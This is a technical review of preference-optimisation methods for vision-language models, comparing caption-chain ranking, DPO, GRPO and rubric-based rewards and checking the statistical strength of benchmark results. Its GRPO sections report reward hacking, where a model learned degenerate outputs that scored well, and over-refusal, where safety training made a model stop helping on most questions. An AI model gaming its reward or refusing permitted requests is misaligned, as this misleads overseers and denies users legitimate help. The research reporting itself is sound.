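DPO on the top two captions is a weak baseline because it learns from only one of the four details in each video. A pair made of the first and last captions would cover all four, but the paper doesn't test one. The comparison therefore tests lists against one particular pair, which is probably not the best one.

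### Scores on the caption benchmarks

The experiments trained two small open VLMs, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 1,000 steps of eight videos per run. Claude then graded the models' captions from 1 to 10 against its own reference captions. The scores for relevance, the main measure of accuracy, were as follows.

| Training | PerceptionLM, MSR-VTT | PerceptionLM, PE-Video | Qwen, MSR-VTT | Qwen, PE-Video |
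|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 6.29 | 6.72 | 6.73 | 6.74 |
| SFT | 6.44 | 6.35 | 7.13 | 7.31 |
| DPO | 7.29 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 7.33 |
| One against many | 7.31 | 7.57 | 7.11 | 7.35 |
| Full ranking | 7.38 | 7.67 | 7.21 | 7.46 |

Full ranking scores best in every column and also leads on descriptiveness and event order, but its lead over DPO is only 0.09 to 0.13 points. On PE-Video, PerceptionLM gains 0.95 points over the untuned model with ranking and 0.85 with DPO. Qwen gains 0.72 points with ranking and 0.57 with plain SFT, and DPO adds almost nothing to the SFT gain.

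The one-against-many loss scored within 0.02 of DPO everywhere, so extra rejected captions did not help when the loss ignored their order, at least in this form. This is the most informative result in the table because the one-against-many and ranking runs used the same captions.

Claude wrote the training captions and the reference captions, and it also graded the results. To check for bias, Blume and colleagues graded the captions again with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its scores were lower, but ranking still led on relevance. For PerceptionLM on PE-Video, DPO scored 5.03, one-against-many 5.06 and ranking 5.14. On METEOR, which measures word overlap with the reference, DPO and one-against-many both scored 0.196 and ranking scored 0.199.

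The untuned Qwen model's scores are almost identical for the two video collections on all four measures, with both judges, although the trained models' scores differ between collections. The table may include the same evaluation twice. Such an error would affect the gains over the untuned model, but not the comparison between losses.

### Other tests

VDC and ARGUS are external benchmarks for detailed video captions. For VDC, a language model answers questions about the video using only the caption. ARGUS penalises invented content and omissions separately. The multiple-choice test has about 2,000 questions about videos, each with five paragraph-length answers. Claude wrote the answers from human descriptions.

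| Model and test | Untuned | SFT | DPO | One against many | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionLM, VDC accuracy (%) | 38.2 | 37.3 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 44.5 |
| PerceptionLM, invented content (lower is better) | 0.679 | 0.712 | 0.570 | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| PerceptionLM, omissions (lower is better) | 0.895 | 0.875 | 0.806 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| PerceptionLM, multiple choice (%) | 61.8 | 61.9 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
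| Qwen, VDC accuracy (%) | 44.3 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen, invented content (lower is better) | 0.664 | 0.703 | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
| Qwen, omissions (lower is better) | 0.820 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| Qwen, multiple choice (%) | 82.0 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

PerceptionLM again gains a little from ranking on the caption tests, but ranking and DPO tie on multiple choice. Qwen's results on VDC are the same for every kind of training. The untuned Qwen hallucinates the least, which Blume and colleagues attribute to its short captions. On multiple choice, Qwen scores 0.6 points higher with ranking than with DPO, a difference of about 12 questions and less than one standard error.

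They also turned chains into questions. For multiple choice, the model ranks the answer options. For yes/no questions, the answer is always "no" and the questions become steadily more wrong, so the model should grow more confident in "no". Ranking prompts has the same theoretical problem with the normaliser as ranking images.

Training on multiple-choice chains alone raised PerceptionLM from 43.3% to 62.6% on a test of matching captions to videos. Adding the yes/no questions gave 64.3%, and adding ordinary caption chains gave 64.9%. All these runs used ranking, so they show that the data is useful but not whether lists work better than single pairs.

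Scores generally rose for both models as training used more captions from each chain. However, a longer chain also makes the ranking loss larger relative to the other term in the training objective, as it did in LPOI. It also needs more computation, and these runs were matched only on the number of training steps. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues compared image lists with pairs at equal training time, but the caption experiments did not include this comparison.

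### What the human judges preferred

People also compared captions from different versions of PerceptionLM on 100 videos per comparison. They preferred the ranking version's captions to the DPO version's 56% of the time and to the one-against-many version's 53% of the time.

With one verdict per video, the 95% interval around 56% runs from about 46% to 66%. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 27% of the time. The human test is therefore compatible with a small benefit from ranking, no benefit, or a slight loss. Detecting a true 56% preference reliably would take about 540 videos.

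In a second pair of comparisons, DPO and one-against-many trained on separately corrupted captions instead of chains. Judges then preferred ranking 61% and 60% of the time. The interval for 61% runs from about 51% to 71%, which is better evidence of a difference, but the methods now also differ in their training data. Blume and colleagues conclude that chains improved the DPO baseline by five points, from 39% to 44%, but the standard error on that change is about seven points.

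### How much comes from the data?

Each separately corrupted caption is the original with one error added, so these rejected captions have no order among themselves. They are closer to the original than the later captions in a chain, so they should be harder to reject and perhaps more useful.

Captions with separate errors turned out to be less useful than chains. With GPT-OSS-20B writing the data and grading the results, PerceptionLM scored 4.90 for relevance after one-against-many training on separate errors and 5.27 after ranking on chains. However, both the data and the loss differed between these runs. When the same judge graded models trained on Claude's chains, moving from one-against-many to ranking added only 0.08 points. If that gain carried over, the loss would account for about a fifth of the 0.37-point gap and the data for the rest. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments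 used different caption writers and different numbers of training steps. A one-against-many run on the GPT-OSS chains would separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

The choice of errors mattered more than the choice of preference loss. When Claude could introduce errors of any type, most concerned objects and their attributes, and PerceptionLM scored 7.48 for relevance after full ranking. On chains where the program picked the error types, it scored 7.67 after full ranking and 7.57 after plain DPO.

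The chains also did better than data made from PerceptionLM's own captions, which GPT-OSS compared in pairs, rewrote, or checked claim by claim. The best of these methods scored 5.13 for relevance, against 5.27 for ranked chains. This suggests that rejected answers need not come from the model in training, although every run also trained directly on the reference caption.

### The vision encoder had to change too

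Developers often freeze the vision encoder during preference training and adjust only the language model. With Qwen on PE-Video, ranking then lost its advantage.

| Training | Relevance, encoder frozen | Relevance, encoder trained | Descriptiveness, encoder frozen | Descriptiveness, encoder trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.31 | 7.34 | 7.24 | 7.25 |
| DPO | 7.33 | 7.35 | 7.23 | 7.25 |
| Full ranking | 7.34 | 7.46 | 7.25 | 7.40 |

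The encoder's vectors probably don't separate some of the details that the chains corrupt. A language model can't learn to tell a red apron from a blue one if the encoder gives it the same vectors for both. SFT and DPO hardly changed, perhaps because they provide much less training on such details.

In the main comparison, Qwen's SFT scores match those from the frozen-encoder run on all four measures, and DPO's relevance score also matches its frozen-encoder run. Some of these baselines may therefore have had a frozen encoder. With the trained-encoder scores, ranking's lead over DPO in relevance shrinks from 0.13 to 0.11.

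Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in *MCM-DPO*, a study of alt-text, the short image descriptions that blind people hear through screen readers. They add up seven pairwise losses, in which the answer, the image, the accompanying post, or some combination of them changes between the preferred and rejected sides. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with SFT and then preference training, freezing the encoder in neither stage, one stage or both. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the text that Pinterest users wrote.

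| Stages that trained the encoder | ROUGE-L, DPO | ROUGE-L, MCM-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.30 | 36.73 |
| Preference training only | 31.33 | 36.51 |
| SFT only | 32.27 | 39.29 |
| Both | 32.71 | 39.54 |

Plain DPO again gained little, while the richer loss gained nearly three points. But here the encoder had to change during SFT, and training it only in the preference stage didn't help. SFT used 202,000 examples and a learning rate 40 times that of the preference stage, so the encoder could change far more. Human judges preferred MCM-DPO with the encoder trained throughout in 32% of cases and the fully frozen version in 11%. On Twitter data, ROUGE-L rose by only about one point.

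Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, trained whole VLMs with either SFT or DPO on the same 20,000 prompts, then tested the vision encoder's features on their own in image classification. In one model, accuracy was 50.5% after DPO and 48.5% after SFT. DPO's gradients were also concentrated on the parts of the image relevant to the question, while SFT's were more scattered.

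The improvement held with a different language model. A new VLM using an encoder from the DPO run averaged 55.6 on a suite of 16 benchmarks, compared with 54.6 for the SFT encoder and 52.4 for the original. Both trained encoders were first trained on three million instruction examples, which probably explains most of the gain over the original. DPO also used two answers per prompt, while SFT used one. Still, the results are good evidence that preference training can improve a model's visual perception as well as change how it words its answers.

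### Keeping the model able to write

The preference losses in the caption-chain experiments also needed a next-token (SFT) loss on the best caption, with a weight of 0.1. Without it, the models' ability to generate text collapsed.

The collapse fits the earlier evidence on falling likelihoods, since captions in a chain are nearly identical. Plackett-Luce also starts by pushing up the second caption, which contains an error, as it did with LPOI's second image. Blume and colleagues therefore warn that an undesirable caption can become more likely.

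They tested a hinge loss as an alternative. It uses plain log-probabilities $\ell_i$, with captions numbered from best to worst, and adds a penalty only when a worse caption is more likely than a better one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\max(0,\ \ell_j-\ell_i).$$

If the right caption has a log-probability of −200 and the corrupted one has −203, the penalty is zero and the pair no longer changes the model, but the Plackett-Luce loss would still widen the gap.

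On PE-Video, PerceptionLM scored 7.58 for relevance with the hinge loss and 7.67 with Plackett-Luce, and its descriptiveness scores were equal. Qwen's relevance scores were 7.34 and 7.46, though the hinge loss did slightly better on the order of events. The hinge loss may have given weaker results because it ignores every pair the untrained model already gets right.

RankNet, an all-pairs logistic loss, also did worse than Plackett-Luce. On the GPT-OSS chains it scored 4.91 for relevance, compared with 5.27 for Plackett-Luce and 4.86 for the hinge loss. Blume and colleagues think RankNet did worse because it has no reference model. All-pairs DPO, which does have one, would be a closer comparison.

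*UniMore* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a hinge loss for a different reason. Some of its rejected captions leave out a detail, such as the colour of a rock, but say nothing false. A hinge loss stops pushing such a caption down once it ranks below the full one by a set margin. *UniMore* compares log-probabilities averaged over tokens. If the full and rejected captions each have 100 tokens, with total log-probabilities of −200 and −203, a margin of 0.1 gives a penalty of $0.1 + 2.00 - 2.03 = 0.07$, so the pair still affects training. *UniMore* also trains on the full caption with an ordinary next-token loss, at full weight instead of 0.1.

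### Lists ordered by model size

Zhang and colleagues' method, AMP, ranks answers by assuming that larger models write better ones. It puts the dataset's reference answer first, followed by answers from LLaVA models with 34, 13, 7 and 2 billion parameters. Using one family of models keeps the style of the answers similar. The assumption is reasonable on average, but a small model will sometimes count objects correctly when a large one doesn't.

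A text check then corrects the order. It extracts noun phrases from each answer and uses CLIP's text encoder to count how many phrases in the reference answer have a close match. It does the same with whole sentences and averages the two results. Because the check doesn't use the image, it penalises answers for omitting true details but not for inventing details.

The check still made a large difference. Untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.01 on MMHal-Bench. After training on four answers per question, it scored 2.79 when the answers were ordered by model size, 2.87 when GPT-4V ranked them, and 3.17 with the text check.

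The loss is all-pairs DPO plus a term that raises the likelihood of the best answer. Zhang and colleagues added this term because the model sometimes repeated words or phrases even though the loss was falling normally. Their comparison of pairs and lists uses a single pool of answers, ranked 1 to 4.

| Pairs in the loss | MMHal-Bench score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 3 | 2.50 | 50% |
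| 1 over 2 | 2.61 | 51% |
| 1 over 2, 2 over 3 | 2.68 | 43% |
| All three pairs among 1, 2 and 3 | 2.79 | 44% |
| 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 4 | 2.85 | 40% |
| All six pairs | 3.17 | 35% |

The best single pair gave about half of the full gain over the untuned model, a much smaller share than DPO achieved in the caption-chain experiment with PerceptionLM. The answers in AMP come from different models and contain naturally occurring mistakes, so each one may add more new information. On a benchmark this small, though, the difference between hallucination rates of 51% and 35% is just over two standard errors.

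Narrow gaps worked better than wide ones here. Training on 3 over 4 scored 2.45, while training on 2 over 4 scored 2.33, even though the preferred answer in the wider pair was better. This weakens the case for pairing the first caption in a chain with the last. But the captions in a chain differ only in visual details, while a wide pair from AMP can also differ in style and length.

AMP's test of list length is harder to interpret. Scores rose from 2.69 with two answers to 2.88 with three and 3.17 with four, then fell to 2.96 with five. But the runs used answers from different models, and the paper reports only the best combination at each length. If every list includes the reference answer, there are four possible combinations for two answers, six for three, four for four and one for five. Picking the best of several results favours the shorter lists, which may explain the drop at five.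 Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the fifth answer added noise.

Noise is a plausible cause, because longer rankings gave mixed results for text models too. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) varied the number of answers and the number of ranked places separately in tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three answers did much better than two. With five answers, ranking only the top two worked best. The suggested reason is that longer rankings depend more on high-quality data. Ranking only the top two drops the later Plackett-Luce steps, which are the most exposed to judging errors. In a caption chain, the order at the bottom is as certain as the order at the top, so chains are close to the best case for a full ranking.

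## Reinforcement learning that scores several answers at once

All the losses so far train on answers sampled and ranked beforehand. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model instead generates several new answers to each prompt during training, and a reward function scores each one. The update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

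GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on its mathematical language model. PPO, the older reinforcement learning method, trains a second model of about the same size as the language model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, which saves a lot of memory.

### From four rewards to an update

Suppose $G$ answers to a prompt get rewards with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $d$. The advantage of answer $i$, whose reward is $r_i$, is

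$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{d}.$$

Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. The clip removes any gain from pushing that ratio further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the intended direction, which keeps each update small. The KL term limits drift from the reference model, as in the goal from which DPO starts.

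In the kitchen example, description A is accurate, B leaves out the oven, C invents a sink, and D invents a sink and a dog. If their rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.316, so A's advantage is $0.4/0.316 = 1.26$. The table also shows two other sets of rewards with the same order, and the pushes that a Plackett-Luce loss on the full ranking would give when all scores are zero.

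| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out rewards | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Advantage | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| One bad answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Advantage | +0.73 | +0.57 | +0.42 | −1.72 |
| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Advantage | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| Plackett-Luce push, all three cases | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

A ranking loss uses only the order of the answers, so it pushes their probabilities in the same way in each case. GRPO uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so in the second case it makes C more likely, because C's reward is nearly as high as A's. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which discards the overall spread of the rewards. Four answers whose rewards differ by at most 0.04 can therefore produce the same update as two good answers and two bad ones.

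If all four answers get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is sensible when all four are right but wasteful when they are all wrong.

### Close to DPO, but with fresh answers

When the reward is simply right or wrong, GRPO and DPO turn out to be close relatives. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping and with updates on whole answers, the GRPO gradient for a group of $K$ answers with $m$ right and $n$ wrong is

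$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big).$$

Here $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers, not DPO's scores. This is an average over all right–wrong pairs, and each pair contributes the same difference as in DPO but with a different weight. In a group of four, the weight is 0.5 with two right answers, 0.43 with one or three, and zero with none or four.

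GRPO lacks DPO's shrinking factor, without which DPO can make a language model degenerate. GRPO can probably do without it because it samples fresh answers during training, so an answer that the model has nearly stopped giving no longer turns up in the groups. A stored bad answer stays in the dataset however unlikely it becomes, and a loss without the factor keeps pushing it down.

Sampling fresh answers during training should also help against likelihood displacement. Starting from outcome B of the first kitchen example, GRPO would sample the unrelated text that was not part of DPO's loss and give it a low reward. Four samples from that model would include at least one "No" 48% of the time, so training on about half the groups would move the model back towards the right answer.

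*DeepSeekMath* includes a fairly clean comparison of training on fresh and stored answers. Its developers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, sampled either once from the starting model or continually from the model as it trained. The two runs performed about equally early on, but the run with continual sampling did clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point.

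Training on stored answers is harder when another model wrote them. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, trained the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on pairs collected for the InternVL family. Plain DPO converged slowly. Running SFT on the preferred answers first, and using the result as the reference model, made training more stable and lowered the final loss. This evidence comes from training curves, not test scores.

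### The price of sampling

GRPO needs new answers at every training step, while DPO reuses answers that were generated once. Generating answers is much slower than reading finished ones because a model produces text one token at a time. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers for each of about 144,000 questions, or 9.2 million answers per pass over the questions, compared with about 256,000 in the whole UltraFeedback dataset.

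Groups may not need to be that large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a paper called *It Takes Two*, in which groups of two matched groups of 16. With one right answer and one wrong one, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the update in effect treats them as a DPO pair. The guide puts the speed-up at about four times, but its own figures imply less. If generation takes 60% of training time, generating an eighth as much text makes training about 2.1 times as fast.

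Small groups also work poorly on hard questions because they often contain no right answer. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, only 18% of pairs contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 81% of groups of 16. The guide recommends pairs only for questions the model answers correctly on roughly 30–70% of attempts.

### Questions without one right answer

Swetha and colleagues developed SMPRO, their group-ranking method, partly because they considered group rewards unsuitable for open-ended questions. They point to Vision-R1, a model trained with GRPO that depends heavily on tasks such as multimodal mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program cannot check the answer to a request like "Describe the image".

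This objection applies to one kind of reward, not to GRPO's update, which accepts any numerical reward. *DeepSeekMath* already used GRPO with a learned reward model. GRPO also does not force an order on equally good answers, since equal rewards give equal advantages.

The objection still partly holds, because a learned reward almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Four accurate descriptions of a kitchen might get the near-tied rewards in the table, and GRPO would then make two of them less likely even though all four are accurate. SMPRO's loss would not rank the four against each other, provided they were correctly placed in one group. So GRPO can handle open-ended questions only if most of the reward differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Work from 2026 tries to improve the reward in two ways.

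### Marking answers against a checklist

Yu and colleagues write a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for every question. Their method, rDPO, works as follows.

1. Four VLMs answer a large pool of questions, and the developers keep only those on which the models disagree.
2. Several stronger models each draft a checklist for the question, and another prompt merges the drafts. Each item has a reference answer and a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and counts as either essential or additional.
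3. The model to be trained writes 32 answers. A 30-billion-parameter judge gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item, and repeats this three times. The answer's reward is the weighted sum of the median marks.
4. The developers form up to four preference pairs per question, choosing the widest gaps in reward, and train with DPO.

A preferred answer must do well on the essential items, and a rejected one must clearly fall short on them. The total score alone could favour the wrong answer. If "mentions nothing that isn't there" is the only essential item, with a weight of 3, and four additional details are worth 1 each, a description that includes all four details but invents a sink scores 4, while an accurate one with none of them scores 3. Dropping the distinction between essential and additional items lowered the score on the developers' own benchmark from 61.01 to 58.36.

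The main experiment used the question sets AI2D, ChartQA (charts) and M3CoT (multi-step reasoning). The comparison run used pairs chosen by whether the final answer was correct.

| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Pairs chosen by final answer | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Pairs chosen by rubric | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

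The damage from the cruder signal is large, but the gain over the untuned model is only 1.55 points. Most of the questions also have checkable answers, so the table is weak evidence about prompts like "Describe the image". The developers' own broader benchmark is closer to such prompts, and there rDPO scored 61.01 against 59.48 for the untuned model.

On five sets of preference comparisons, the rubrics raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the recorded preference from 71.73% to 74.83%, about level with GPT-5.4 (74.91%). On one of the five sets, the judge was less accurate with the rubrics.

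Yu and colleagues leave the use of rubric rewards in GRPO to future work. Their current method trains on at most eight of the 32 answers to each question, while GRPO would use all of them. GRPO would also use the total rubric score as the reward, so the description with the invented sink would get a higher reward than the bare one unless a developer built the essential items into the reward.

### One reward model, all the answers

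An ordinary reward model reads the prompt and one answer, then outputs a score, so it has to read the image four times to compare four answers. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead join all the answers into one sequence after the prompt, with a special token between them, and run the model once. A small network turns the model's internal vector at the end of each answer into that answer's score. The training loss has the same form as Softmax-DPO's.

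Scoring several answers at once suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean and so needs only scores that are comparable within the group. The scores of later answers can take account of earlier answers, but the first answer's score can't depend on the others, because the model reads from left to right. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training to prevent a bias towards any position.

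Scoring four answers jointly was about twice as fast as scoring them separately on image questions, and up to 3.9 times as fast on video, where visual input makes up most of the sequence. Built on Molmo2-4B, an open VLM, the joint scorer averaged 64.8% accuracy over six benchmarks, against 54.0% for a one-answer reward model trained on the same data. On Qwen3-VL-4B the gap was smaller, at 65.1% to 63.0%. Training with a Plackett-Luce loss on the full ranking gave slightly lower accuracy than training to pick the best answer (63.8% against 64.8%).

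Yang and colleagues then trained Molmo2-4B with GRPO on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four answers each.

| Molmo2-4B | WildVision win rate (%) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| GRPO, one-answer reward model | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |
| GRPO, joint reward model | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |

Scores on 24 standard tests also held up. This is the most direct answer to Swetha and colleagues, who thought group rewards were unsuitable for these prompts.

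The one-answer row is the best of four runs. In one of the others, the model ended up answering every input with repeated exclamation marks. In another, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. Both are cases of reward hacking, where the model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not.

Yang and colleagues attribute the joint model's stability to its direct comparison of the answers. They may be right, but none of the four one-answer runs used the joint run's learning rate and KL weight. The one-answer reward model built on Molmo2 may also have been worse at judging answers. Repeating the test with the two Qwen3-VL reward models, which are nearly equal in accuracy, would help separate these explanations.

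Even the joint model is far from reliable at judging answers. It picked the best of four answers 62.5% of the time on images and 50.7% on video, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Safer, and much less useful

Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on the same data at three model sizes. They started from Qwen3-VL and used 39,369 preference pairs, of which 30,000 were about helpfulness and the rest ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one. SIUO tests safety when the risk comes from the combination of picture and text. Its three scores are the percentages of answers that are safe, effective, and both. The last column averages eight measures of safety, open-ended help and general ability, including only the "both" score from SIUO.

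| Model | Training | SIUO safe | SIUO effective | SIUO both | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Untuned | 43.1 | 49.7 | 9.6 | 84.6 | 60.1 | 56.9 |
| 2B | DPO | 70.7 | 26.3 | 7.2 | 83.4 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| 2B | PPO | 72.5 | 23.4 | 3.6 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 59.2 |
| 2B | GRPO | 67.7 | 28.1 | 5.4 | 92.3 | 68.1 | 61.3 |
| 4B | Untuned | 43.7 | 92.2 | 40.7 | 114.0 | 79.9 | 70.9 |
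| 4B | DPO | 47.9 | 83.2 | 37.2 | 113.7 | 78.0 | 70.7 |
| 4B | PPO | 50.3 | 88.0 | 43.1 | 114.1 | 80.8 | 72.0 |
| 4B | GRPO | 70.7 | 24.0 | 9.6 | 117.5 | 80.9 | 70.5 |
| 8B | Untuned | 51.5 | 87.4 | 41.9 | 122.6 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| 8B | DPO | 53.9 | 83.8 | 43.1 | 115.9 | 81.8 | 73.4 |
| 8B | PPO | 52.1 | 85.4 | 43.7 | 125.3 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| 8B | GRPO | 61.5 | 54.1 | 32.1 | 110.0 | 80.7 | 71.3 |

At 4B, GRPO raised SIUO safety by 27 points but cut effectiveness from 92.2% to 24.0%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimised the safety signal and learned to refuse too broadly. The "both" column supports this explanation. Of the 4B model's effective answers, 60% were unsafe after GRPO, compared with 56% before training, so the model had mostly stopped helping on this kind of question rather than learned to help more safely.

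The same thing happened at 2B with all three methods, so it isn't specific to group rewards. At 4B and 8B, it happened on this scale only with GRPO. The cause could be GRPO itself or a stronger setting, such as a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty.

On the 4B model, GRPO beat DPO on all three open-ended benchmarks and both general ones. Their averages are nearly equal only because of SIUO. Without the "both" column, GRPO averages 79.2 and DPO 75.5, but one of the remaining columns is a safety test on which GRPO gained 17.5 points, and some of that gain may come from refusals. On the 8B model, GRPO lost 12.6 points on LLaVA-Wild and did worse than DPO overall.

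Zou and colleagues use the three methods as baselines for their own, PrefMind. In PrefMind, two copies of the model discuss which answer in a pair is better, and one of them then writes an improved answer. It compares each reward with a running average from earlier batches instead of the current group's mean, so it still penalises a batch of uniformly bad answers. PrefMind had the best averages at 4B (73.3) and 8B (76.4) and kept SIUO effectiveness above 86% at both sizes, but it fell behind GRPO and DPO at 2B.

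### What open models use

*InternVL3.5* (2025) follows supervised fine-tuning with mixed preference optimisation, which includes a DPO loss on stored pairs, and then with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO that samples fresh groups of answers. Its developers present this as an efficient way to combine the strengths of offline and online training.

*Vero* (2026), an open training recipe for visual reasoning, also uses GSPO. GSPO computes the same kind of group advantage as GRPO, but it averages the change in log-probability over the whole answer before clipping, while GRPO clips token by token. Both recipes leave out the KL penalty towards a reference model.

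*LoopVL* (2026) uses GRPO with the simplest reward, a positive number if the final answer matches the reference and zero otherwise. It raises the limit on answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens during training and samples fewer answers per question as the limit grows, which controls the amount of generated text.

Training on pairs also remains common. Yu and colleagues describe DPO as a common way to align VLMs, citing the technical reports of InternVL3.5, MiMo-VL, Keye-VL 1.5 and Qwen3-VL, although the citations don't show how much each model relies on DPO. They also found that adding an SFT term to DPO, as mixed preference optimisation does, worsened results in most domains but improved counting.

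In their reinforcement learning stages, InternVL3.5, Vero and LoopVL sample several new answers per prompt and train on the rewards for those answers, not on a ranked list. They do this mostly for reasoning tasks where correctness is easy to check.

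## How far the reported gains can be trusted

SMPRO's largest lead over SeVa is 27.4 points, on the cognition part of MME. Its leads on the other benchmarks are at most 4.2 points. The cognition score depends on only 130 images, so a few answers can move it by 27 points.

### Counting the changed answers

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs each image with two yes/no questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A task's score is the percentage of questions the model gets right plus the percentage of images for which it gets both questions right. Each task is therefore worth up to 200 points, and the four cognition tasks together are worth up to 800.

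| Task | Images | Questions | Points for one more right answer | Points if the other question on that image was already right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 70 | 140 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Arithmetic | 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Translating Chinese text | 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Reading code | 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Five answers are enough to produce SMPRO's lead. Three worth 7.5 points each and two worth 2.5 points each total 27.5, which matches the reported lead after rounding. The average answer across all 260 questions is worth 3.1 points, so the lead more likely comes from nine answers.

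Both models answered the same questions, but Swetha and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't see which answers changed. Suppose SMPRO got ten questions right that SeVa got wrong, and five wrong that SeVa got right. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time. Arithmetic, translation and code also account for three quarters of the score, which makes it an odd measure of the effect of ranking image descriptions.

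The experiments on the number of groups have a worse problem, because every run scored below random guessing. Guessing averages 300 points, and answering "yes" to everything scores 200. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 240 before training and 254 in its best run. It probably favoured one answer heavily, and a slight change in that bias can move the score either way. The runs are therefore poor evidence that three groups work better than two.

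MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so one more or one fewer hallucinated answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. The rates in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* correspond to the following counts.

| Answers with a hallucination, out of 96 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36 | 11 | 18 |
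| Three random images | 35 | 16 | 16 |
| Three chosen images (MISP-DPO) | 31 | 11 | 13 |

Chosen images beat random images by three to five answers on each of the three models. The combined counts are 55 and 67 out of 288, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors if the answers are independent. The consistent advantage is some evidence for choosing the images, but the test is too small to be conclusive.

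Converting percentages into counts also exposes mistakes. The paper reports a hallucination rate of 49.81% for mDPO on LLaVA, but no whole number of answers out of 96 or fewer gives that percentage. For the two Qwen models, the rates for the untuned model and two rival methods correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 94, so two answers in those runs probably went ungraded, which matters because the leads are so small.

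Training each model several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. For LPOI, Pesaran zadeh and colleagues trained Idefics2 three times with each of three dataset sizes, from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, and report the average and spread on MMHal-Bench, where LPOI led DPO and mDPO at every size. They don't mention repeated runs for their other models and benchmarks, and the papers on SMPRO and MISP-DPO report none.

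LPOI's results on naming objects that aren't in the image hold up fairly well by this standard, since Object HalBench uses 300 descriptions. LPOI leads mDPO by about 1.8 standard errors on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 2.4 on the 13B model. Its lead on MMHal-Bench is weaker. When Pesaran zadeh and colleagues trained Idefics2 on 15,000 examples for one pass, LPOI scored 2.75 on that benchmark and mDPO scored 2.74.

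### Different baselines for the same model

The untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B model should have the same MMHal-Bench score in every paper, but it doesn't.

| Source of the scores | Untuned | With DPO | With mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO paper | 2.19 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| LPOI paper | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| MISP-DPO paper | 2.78 | 3.29 | 2.99 |

The MISP-DPO paper reports a higher score for the untuned model than the LPOI paper reports for the same model after LPOI training (2.40). Comparing scores across the two papers would therefore suggest that LPOI made the model worse.

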